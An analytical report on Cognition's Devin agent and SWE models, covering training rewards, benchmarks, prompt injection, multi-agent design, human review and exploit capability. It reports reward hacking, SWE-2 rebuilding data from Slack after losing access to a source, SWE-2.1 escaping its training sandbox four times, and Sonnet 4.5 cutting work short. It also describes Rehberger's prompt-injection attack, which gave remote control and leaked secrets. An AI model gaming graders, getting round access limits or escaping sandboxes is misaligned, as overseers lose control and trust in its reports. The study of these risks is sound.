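
Cognition also changed how it rewards efficiency. Users had complained that SWE-1.7 explored too much on simple tasks. For SWE-2, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the reward was

R = S − λC

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ is a penalty that depends on how much effort the user has asked for. If λ were 0.1 per dollar, a success that cost $2 would earn 0.8 and one that cost $6 would earn 0.4. Such penalties can backfire. When the Kevin team penalised long answers in one experiment, the model stopped writing out its reasoning within ten training steps. SWE-2 avoided that outcome. In the median run at medium effort, it began changing code after 18 steps, where SWE-1.7 had taken 48, and it scored higher.

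Reward hacking remained a concern in these larger runs. For SWE-1.7, Cognition changed training tasks to make them harder to cheat on. For SWE-2, it used earlier versions of the model to strengthen the programs that grade the attempts. These precautions make sense because, during the work on Kevin, a stronger model found a gap the first checks had missed.

Some unwanted behaviour came from the base model, Kimi K2.7. Cognition reported that Kimi K2.7 completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse over human-rights concerns, and said that it had trained SWE-1.7 to behave differently. In Cognition's tests of one surveillance scenario, Kimi K2.7 complied in all eight trials and SWE-1.7 refused in all eight. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but one scenario is little evidence of how SWE-1.7 handles others.

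Other behaviour is less clearly unwanted. When SWE-2 could not reach a data source it needed, it reconstructed the data from Slack messages it could already access. Cognition counts this as resourcefulness within the user's boundaries, though a user who had closed the data source on purpose might disagree. In a test Cognition had set up to catch escapes, SWE-2.1 found new flaws in its training sandbox four times.

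### Why Cognition trains models at all

Cognition can already buy stronger models, so it trains its own to be faster and cheaper. Speed was the first reason, since a programmer who waits 20 seconds for each answer loses concentration, but price has become more important. Cognition says SWE-2 costs about a quarter as much as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two coding tests, FrontierCode 1.1 and DeepSWE. SWE-2 Flash costs a fifth as much as SWE-2. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) argues that smaller models can now handle much of an agent's everyday work, such as reviewing code and updating documentation.

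SWE-2 Flash is also for customers who want an American model that they can run on their own computers, although Cognition has not yet publicly released the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Having its own models also gives Cognition some protection if a supplier withdraws access, as Anthropic was able to do with Windsurf's access to Claude in 2025. Moonshot cannot take back a base model that Cognition has already downloaded, though Cognition still depends on other companies to release new base models.

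Cognition's own models have not replaced the models it buys from other companies. Two days after SWE-1.7 launched, Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) reported that Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research, had tested nearly every Claude model inside Devin, and that Claude Fable 5 was the first he would trust to run overnight. Anthropic published this to promote its model, but Alberti had helped train SWE-1.7 and had little reason to favour a competitor.

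### How Cognition tests agents

Cognition described its testing methods in detail in September 2024, after OpenAI had given it early access to o1, a model that reasons before it answers. *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o inside a simplified version of Devin. In one task, Devin had to use two software libraries to analyse the mood of a social media post. The task was designed to produce an error about a third library, emoji, and the right solution was to install an older version of it. Devin often made mistakes at this step with GPT-4o, but it consistently found the solution online with o1-preview.

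A unit test alone can't grade this kind of task. In another task from the same internal benchmark, cognition-golden, Devin built a web page of charts from a live data feed. A second program played the user and asked for a particular password. An evaluator agent then logged in with that password, counted the charts, checked that a power gauge read within 10% of 170 kilowatts, and searched the machine's logs to see where the data came from. Cognition checked these evaluators against cases with known answers, and people reviewed the evidence the evaluators collected.

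The version of Devin that customers used scored 74.2% on cognition-golden. It had trained on other tasks from the same benchmark, but not on the test tasks. Cognition kept the benchmark private, so outsiders could not repeat the test. The score is not comparable with Devin's 13.86% on SWE-bench six months earlier.

For SWE-1.6, Cognition turned to the public SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) had recommended. But Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes on that benchmark came from looking up the known fix. Jain works for Cursor, a rival of Cognition, and did not report that SWE-1.6 did the same. Cognition's main safeguard, keeping the test projects out of its training data, would not have prevented SWE-1.6 from looking up fixes during the test.

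FrontierCode, launched on 8 June 2026, is Cognition's attempt to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*) recruited more than 20 open-source maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each of 150 tasks. The instructions are short, and the model has to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would. The maintainers also wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria are blocking, which means that failing them would stop a merge, and a change that fails any of these scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted sum of all the criteria, which include the quality of the tests and whether the change stays within its task. In the earlier example of the online shop, an agent might correct the total in the basket but leave the same bug on the payment page. If the maintainer had made fixing both a blocking criterion, the agent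 would score zero.

In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks (called Main), and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a more demanding version from October, with larger changes and 43% more blocking criteria. In 80% of its tasks, the model solution differs from the change that the project merged. The benchmark may therefore require more than maintainers do in practice, and its scores do not predict merge rates.

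### How close the models are to the best

Cognition described SWE-1.7 as having "frontier-level intelligence" and SWE-2 as its closest model yet to the frontier, meaning the best models available. SWE-2 was 3 points behind GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 1.1 but 19 points behind on version 2.0.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
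| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

SWE-2 probably fell far behind on version 2.0 because version 1.1 was too easy to separate the leading models from the next group. Grok, Gemini and Muse Wonder also fell far behind. Cognition may have tuned SWE-2 to version 1.1 to some extent, since those three models scored below SWE-2 on that version and overtook it on version 2.0. But tuning is unlikely to be the main reason, because it should have made SWE-2's lead over its base model shrink on the new version, and the lead was 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0. The gap had already appeared in September on Terminal-Bench 4, a test of command-line work, where SWE-2 scored 27.3% and GPT-6 Astra 57.9%.

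SWE-2.1 came much closer four weeks after the release of FrontierCode 2.0. Cognition compared it on five benchmarks with other models, including Kimi K3.1, Moonshot's own update.

| Benchmark | SWE-2 | SWE-2.1 | Kimi K3.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 24.1 | 41.3 | 19.9 | 47.3 |
| SWE-Atlas QA | 63.7 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 24.2 | 50.0 | 59.7 | 65.8 |
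| SWE Marathon v1.2 | 32.5 | 54.9 | 38.8 | 73.1 |
| ProgramBench | 17.0 | 44.0 | 31.5 | 65.0 |

SWE-2.1 improved on every test, so Cognition did not simply train it for FrontierCode. But it is within about 6 points of Opus 5.5 only on FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas QA, and is 16 to 21 points behind on the rest. Its lead over Kimi K3.1 is also largest on FrontierCode, and it trails Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench. Similarly, SWE-2 Flash scores higher than the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on FrontierCode 2.0 (24.0 to 19.3) but much lower on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (20.0 to 42.3).

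Cognition tests its own models on FrontierCode, a benchmark it created. Maintainers wrote the tasks, although a commenter in a Hacker News discussion of *SWE-1.7 Reach Near GPT 5.5 and Opus Intelligence* suggested that Cognition's model did well because its training data and the benchmark both came from records of Devin's use. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored higher than SWE-1.7, though the commenter implied that it ranked first.

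FrontierCode and Cognition's models do share some contributors, though. Tomer Nosrati and Martin McKeaveney, two of the maintainers who worked on FrontierCode, are among the contractors Cognition thanked for work on data and tools for SWE-1.6. Several Cognition researchers also worked on both. Cognition's models may therefore learn the same idea of good code that FrontierCode rewards, even if they are never trained on its tasks. The effect was not large at first, since SWE-1.6 scored only 9.4% on FrontierCode 1.1.

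## Security, autonomy and the human's role

At work, Devin can run commands on a machine that often holds a customer's code and passwords. It also reads bug reports and web pages written by strangers, whereas in a benchmark all the instructions come from the testers. Reading strangers' text exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user.

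### Prompt injection

A language model receives the engineer's request, the project's files and the contents of a web page as one stream of text. Training makes the model more likely to follow only the engineer's instructions, but does not guarantee it. A chatbot that follows instructions planted in the text may give a bad answer, but a coding agent can act on them with all the access its user has granted. In the online shop example, Devin reads customers' complaints about the basket in a session that might also hold the key to the shop's database.

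Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, paid $500 for a month of Devin in 2025 to test this risk. *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, reports that planted text could lead Devin to run malicious software, which gave him remote control of its virtual machine. An attacker with that control could take the passwords and keys stored there and use them to reach the customer's other systems. Devin often stopped the malicious program quickly, but secrets could leave the machine within milliseconds, too fast for a person watching the session to intervene. Another post, *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, describes other ways Devin could send private data to an outsider.

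Rehberger reported the problem to Cognition on 6 April 2025, and the company acknowledged it a few days later. After more than 120 days, Cognition had not answered his questions about fixes, so he published his findings in August without knowing whether the problem had been fixed.

Devin's competitors had similar weaknesses. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) noted that every tool Rehberger had covered by mid-August was vulnerable, including Codex, Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. Willison also quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote that month that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". But many vendors fixed what Rehberger reported, according to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), so Cognition's silence is harder to excuse than the vulnerability.

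Cognition has since described controls like the ones Rehberger recommended. Wu told Shao that administrators choose which repositories and tools each Devin Bot can access, and that network controls are meant to block unauthorised data transfers even if the model follows malicious instructions. Such controls limit the damage from an attack but do not help the model recognise one. Their effectiveness also depends on how customers configure them. *Devin Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by the security vendor Adversa AI, found that Devin's documented default settings included no filter on incoming text and no approval step before actions.

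Wu also points out that Bots run on separate cloud computers, away from the passwords on engineers' laptops. Cable (2026) explains in *A Practical Guide to Security in November 2026*, on Cognition's blog, that an attacker who compromises an agent on a developer's laptop can reach everything the developer can. A separate machine protects the laptop but not the secrets that the customer has given to Devin, which Rehberger showed an attacker could take. Isolation can also fail. Cable lists a recent flaw in KVM, a widely used system for running virtual machines, that let code inside a virtual machine take over the host computer.

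### One agent or several

Cognition long had an engineering reason to have a single agent control each task. In his June 2025 essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan, its chief product officer, argued that agents need to share their full history of work, because every action involves decisions that nobody writes down, and agents that cannot see each other's decisions will make conflicting ones. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl, 2025) compares the loss of information between agents to a game of telephone.

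Yan's example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. A lead agent asks one subagent to build the background and another to build the bird. The first misunderstands and produces scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros. The second produces a bird that does not move like the one in the game. The lead agent must then combine two pieces that do not fit. Showing both subagents the original request would prevent some misunderstandings, but they might still draw the bird and the background in different styles. If two agents separately settle five such details, with two equally reasonable options for each, they have a 1 in 32 chance of agreeing on all five.

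Yan preferred a single agent that works through the task in order and can see its earlier decisions. When the history outgrows the context window, another model compresses it into the main events and decisions. This is hard to do well, because a detail the model drops as minor may matter later. Even so, he thought this design was better than several agents working together. In a passage quoted in *Context Engineering* (Antonelli, 2025), he said such collaboration produced only "fragile systems" in 2025. He was optimistic about it in the long run.

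Anthropic described the opposite experience that same month. On its internal test of research tasks, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with subagents running Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. *Evaluating the hype* quotes figures showing that single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and groups of agents about 15 times as many, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra computation.

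The two findings are compatible because the tasks were different. Agents can read separate documents without interfering with each other, but when they edit the same program they can easily break each other's work. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, drew the same distinction between reading and writing, according to Plushcap's *How and when to build multi-agent systems*.

A single agent on a long task depends heavily on its context window, and this caused trouble when Cognition rebuilt Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model tracked how much of the window it had left. *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (Kellogg, 2025), citing Cognition's account, reports that the model summarised its work aggressively near the end of the window and wrote notes to itself in files. It also took shortcuts and finished tasks early when it seemed to be running out of space, behaviour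 that became known as "context anxiety". According to *The model that learned to worry* (fischerafael), its estimates of the remaining space were precise but consistently too low.

Cognition fixed this by switching on a test version of the model with a context window of one million tokens, but letting Devin use only 200,000 of them. The model then behaved as if it had plenty of room and stopped cutting work short, although Devin had no more usable space than before. Unfinished work of this kind is also a problem for supervisors, because a pull request can look complete when the agent has skipped its last steps.

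By March 2026 Cognition was itself dividing large tasks between agents. Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) explains that when one agent handles too much in a session, "context accumulates, focus degrades" and the work gets worse. A coordinating Devin therefore splits the task, gives each part to another Devin with a fresh context window, resolves conflicts and combines the results. It can also read the full record of each agent's work, which partly meets Yan's demand for shared history, but the other agents do not automatically see one another's records.

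Yan revisited the subject in April, ten months after his essay. In a post reproduced by traeai, Cognition wrote that "the landscape is different" and that it now used several agents for "a few specific flows". According to gu-log's *multi-agent*, his revised rule allows one agent to write while the others advise. For example, a second agent reviews the finished code without seeing the first one's reasoning, or a model from another company helps with a hard question.

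Several Devins can change code at the same time without breaking this rule if each part of the job has a single writer. Cognition's examples are jobs such as replacing one set of icons with another throughout a website, where the parts are nearly independent. Yan's argument still applies to tasks whose parts depend on each other, such as building Flappy Bird, and the coordinating agent has to recognise these tasks. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* reports that Cognition has hierarchies of agents working on week-long tasks, but still finds it hard to train models to delegate and to communicate with each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that agents in teams checked less, and ignored problems more often, than an agent working alone.

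### How Cognition tells customers to supervise Devin

Cognition advises customers to give coding agents more guidance than the phrase "AI software engineer" suggests they need. *Coding Agents 101* (2025), its guide to using any coding agent, recommends treating the agent as "a junior coding partner whose decision-making can be unreliable". It advises engineers to explain how to do the task as well as what to do, name the part of the code where the agent should start, and warn it about likely mistakes. If the agent repeatedly fails to make progress, the guide recommends starting again with a fresh one, since agents are worse at repairing a mess than at writing new code.

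Larger tasks need checkpoints. For a feature that affects a database, a server and a website, the guide suggests that the agent first plan the database changes and then wait while the engineer applies them. The agent then builds the server part and, only after another check, the website. The guide estimates that engineers can realistically save about 80% of their time on tasks that would take one to six hours.

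If each task still needs 20% of the time it used to take, an engineer who does nothing but supervise can complete at most

1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

times as much work. This happens to match the limit of about five "interns" that the engineer at Liquid AI found in practice. A faster agent does not raise the limit unless it also reduces the time people spend on instructions and checks.

The guide's security advice is sensible but incomplete. It recommends separate accounts for the agent, read-only access where possible and no access to systems that serve real customers. It does not mention prompt injection, although Rehberger had reported his findings two months earlier. It describes how Cognition logs its own agent's browser in to services in advance, which is convenient but gives an attacker more to steal.

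Devin now depends much less on requests. Since September 2026, Cognition has described automations that start work from events in Slack, GitHub and other systems, and predicted that agents will become "proactive by default". Devin also does more when production systems fail. The 2025 guide said that AI was not very good at debugging live services and should usually just flag suspicious errors. Sixteen months later, Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that Devin handled half of the incidents at AngelList, an investment platform, from start to finish on its own. They attribute the change to better models. They say earlier models settled on an explanation too early and attempted large code changes when undoing a recent update would have been enough.

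Cognition's *SDLC Integration*, part of Devin's documentation, promises "No automatic actions without human approval". Automations keep that promise only if writing a rule in advance counts as approval, because the engineer writes the rule before seeing the event that triggers it. Prompt injection also undermines the promise, because the model may treat planted text as an engineer's instruction.

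Customers can set narrower limits. Cognition says that Devin's command-line version, which runs on the user's own computer, reads files freely by default but asks before changing a file or running a command. A Bot has its own budget and can contact a colleague in Slack when it is blocked or needs a decision. AI Engineer's *AI software engineering agents* notes that engineers decide what a Bot may change and when it must ask.

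### Whether review is enough

The main argument for human review is that it lets a team use an unreliable agent without shipping its mistakes. Companies already review their employees' code, and Devin's pull requests go through the same checks. Cognition's experience supports keeping these checks. Yan argued on the Latent Space podcast that automatically merging agents' code stops working after about two weeks.

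Review works less well when agents produce more code than people can read closely. For example, Cal.com maintainers merged Devin's speed improvement in 1.1 hours without reporting a measurement of their own. Frequent requests for approval can also weaken review. Users of an early version of SWE-1.6 had to approve a command every 10 to 20 seconds, and someone interrupted that often will be tempted to choose the command-line version's option to always allow that action.

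Cognition's partial answer is to have agents review code before people do. ZenML reports that Devin Review finds an average of two bugs per pull request and that 58% of them are severe. That averages more than one severe bug per pull request, so the extra check is worthwhile. But the figures don't show how many bugs Devin Review misses or how many of its warnings are false, and a customer needs to know both before relying on it instead of a person.

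Pull request review also comes too late to prevent some kinds of harm. A stolen password has already left the machine by the time an engineer reads the code, and a Bot that changes a live service may cause an outage before it proposes any code. Limiting access protects better in these cases. Willison (2026) recommends a sandbox, restricted network access, monitoring and no exposed credentials for coding agents that run unattended. Devin's virtual machine provides the sandbox, but the customer has to decide how much access Devin gets inside it.

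### Programming jobs

Wu told TechCrunch that Cognition has never thought of Devin as a replacement for people, according to a summary of the interview in AI Directory's *AI coding agents shouldn't replace humans*. He told Shao that software is becoming "self-driving", but that people will always choose the destination. Cognition argues that the world wants far more software than it can build, so cheaper programming will lead to more software.

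This is plausible, but it depends heavily on how much demand grows. If every engineer could produce five times as much, companies would have to want five times as much software to keep the same number of engineers. Cognition also has a commercial reason to reassure programmers, because they often help choose their employers' tools.

Evidence from customers is mixed. A joint venture of the carmakers Rivian and Volkswagen moved several engineers from investigating faults back to product work after adopting Devin, according to Rachleff and colleagues. Citi's chief executive, Jane Fraser, linked the 30% cut in the bank's spending on technology vendors to bringing work back in-house. That may have benefited the bank's own engineers and taken work from staff at its suppliers.

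Junior programmers have the most reason to worry, since Cognition compares agents to junior colleagues and says that senior engineers learn to use them fastest. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports, from US payroll records, that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. The fall began before Devin was on sale and while technology companies were cutting back after the pandemic, so coding agents cannot explain all of it. If the fall continues, companies may later lack senior engineers experienced enough to supervise agents.

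### Finding and exploiting security flaws

The skills that let an agent fix security flaws also help an attacker exploit them. Cognition said in December 2026 that about 20% of Devin sessions involved security. Cognition's *Devin Security* (2026) describes a service that searches a company's code for flaws, identifies the ones an attacker could exploit, and writes and tests the fixes. Its most thorough scans use Anthropic's Claude Mythos and similar models. Cognition has promised customers hundreds of millions of dollars in credits for scans and repairs.

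A person must approve any proposal to lower a flaw's risk rating, which is sensible because a wrong downgrade could leave a dangerous flaw open without anyone noticing. Customers can also let Devin change firewall rules or cut off public access to a service while it prepares a repair. This protects the service sooner, but a mistake could take it offline.

Cognition's own models have become much better at turning software flaws into working attacks. The table shows results that Cognition published for two tests of this ability. In ExploitGym, a model must capture a "flag", a hidden piece of text, to show that it has broken in.

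| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym, intended attack | ExploitGym, any flag captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 36.1% | 12.1% | 18.1% |
| SWE-2.1 | 80.0% | 27.3% | 44.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 74.7% | 20.7% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 34.5% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 100% | – | – |

SWE-2.1 more than doubled SWE-2's scores within eleven weeks, though stronger models were already available. It used a route other than the intended attack in about 39% of the cases where it captured a flag. It captured more flags the longer it ran, in runs of up to six hours, so limiting its running time restricts what an attacker could do with it.

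Cognition took precautions during training and at release. Its staff had attacked the training sandbox to find weaknesses, but SWE-2.1 later found four more. Each escape set off an alarm, and Cognition says researchers responded immediately.

The released SWE-2.1 has safeguards against what Cognition calls "a narrow set of high-harm activities". That description is too general for outsiders to judge what a malicious customer could still do. Defenders sometimes need the blocked abilities, for example to prove that a flaw in their own software is dangerous, so Cognition is adding a less restricted version, SWE-2.1 Cyber, to Devin Security. The safety of that version depends partly on Cognition checking who its customers are and whose systems they scan. The company's website has an acceptable use policy, a security page and a page for reporting vulnerabilities, but these will help researchers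 like Rehberger only if Cognition responds to their reports.

Cognition wants some customers to run SWE-2 Flash on their own computers, which would make misuse harder to prevent. Anyone who holds a model's weights can train away its safeguards and use it unobserved, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Cognition's training raised the model's ExploitBench score from 11.3% to 34.8%, and the company says it has not published the weights yet because of the risk of misuse. It plans to share them securely with trusted companies and research labs. The Chinese models GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash have similar scores, 36.0% and 31.1%, so withholding SWE-2 Flash will do little to stop attackers who can download models like these.
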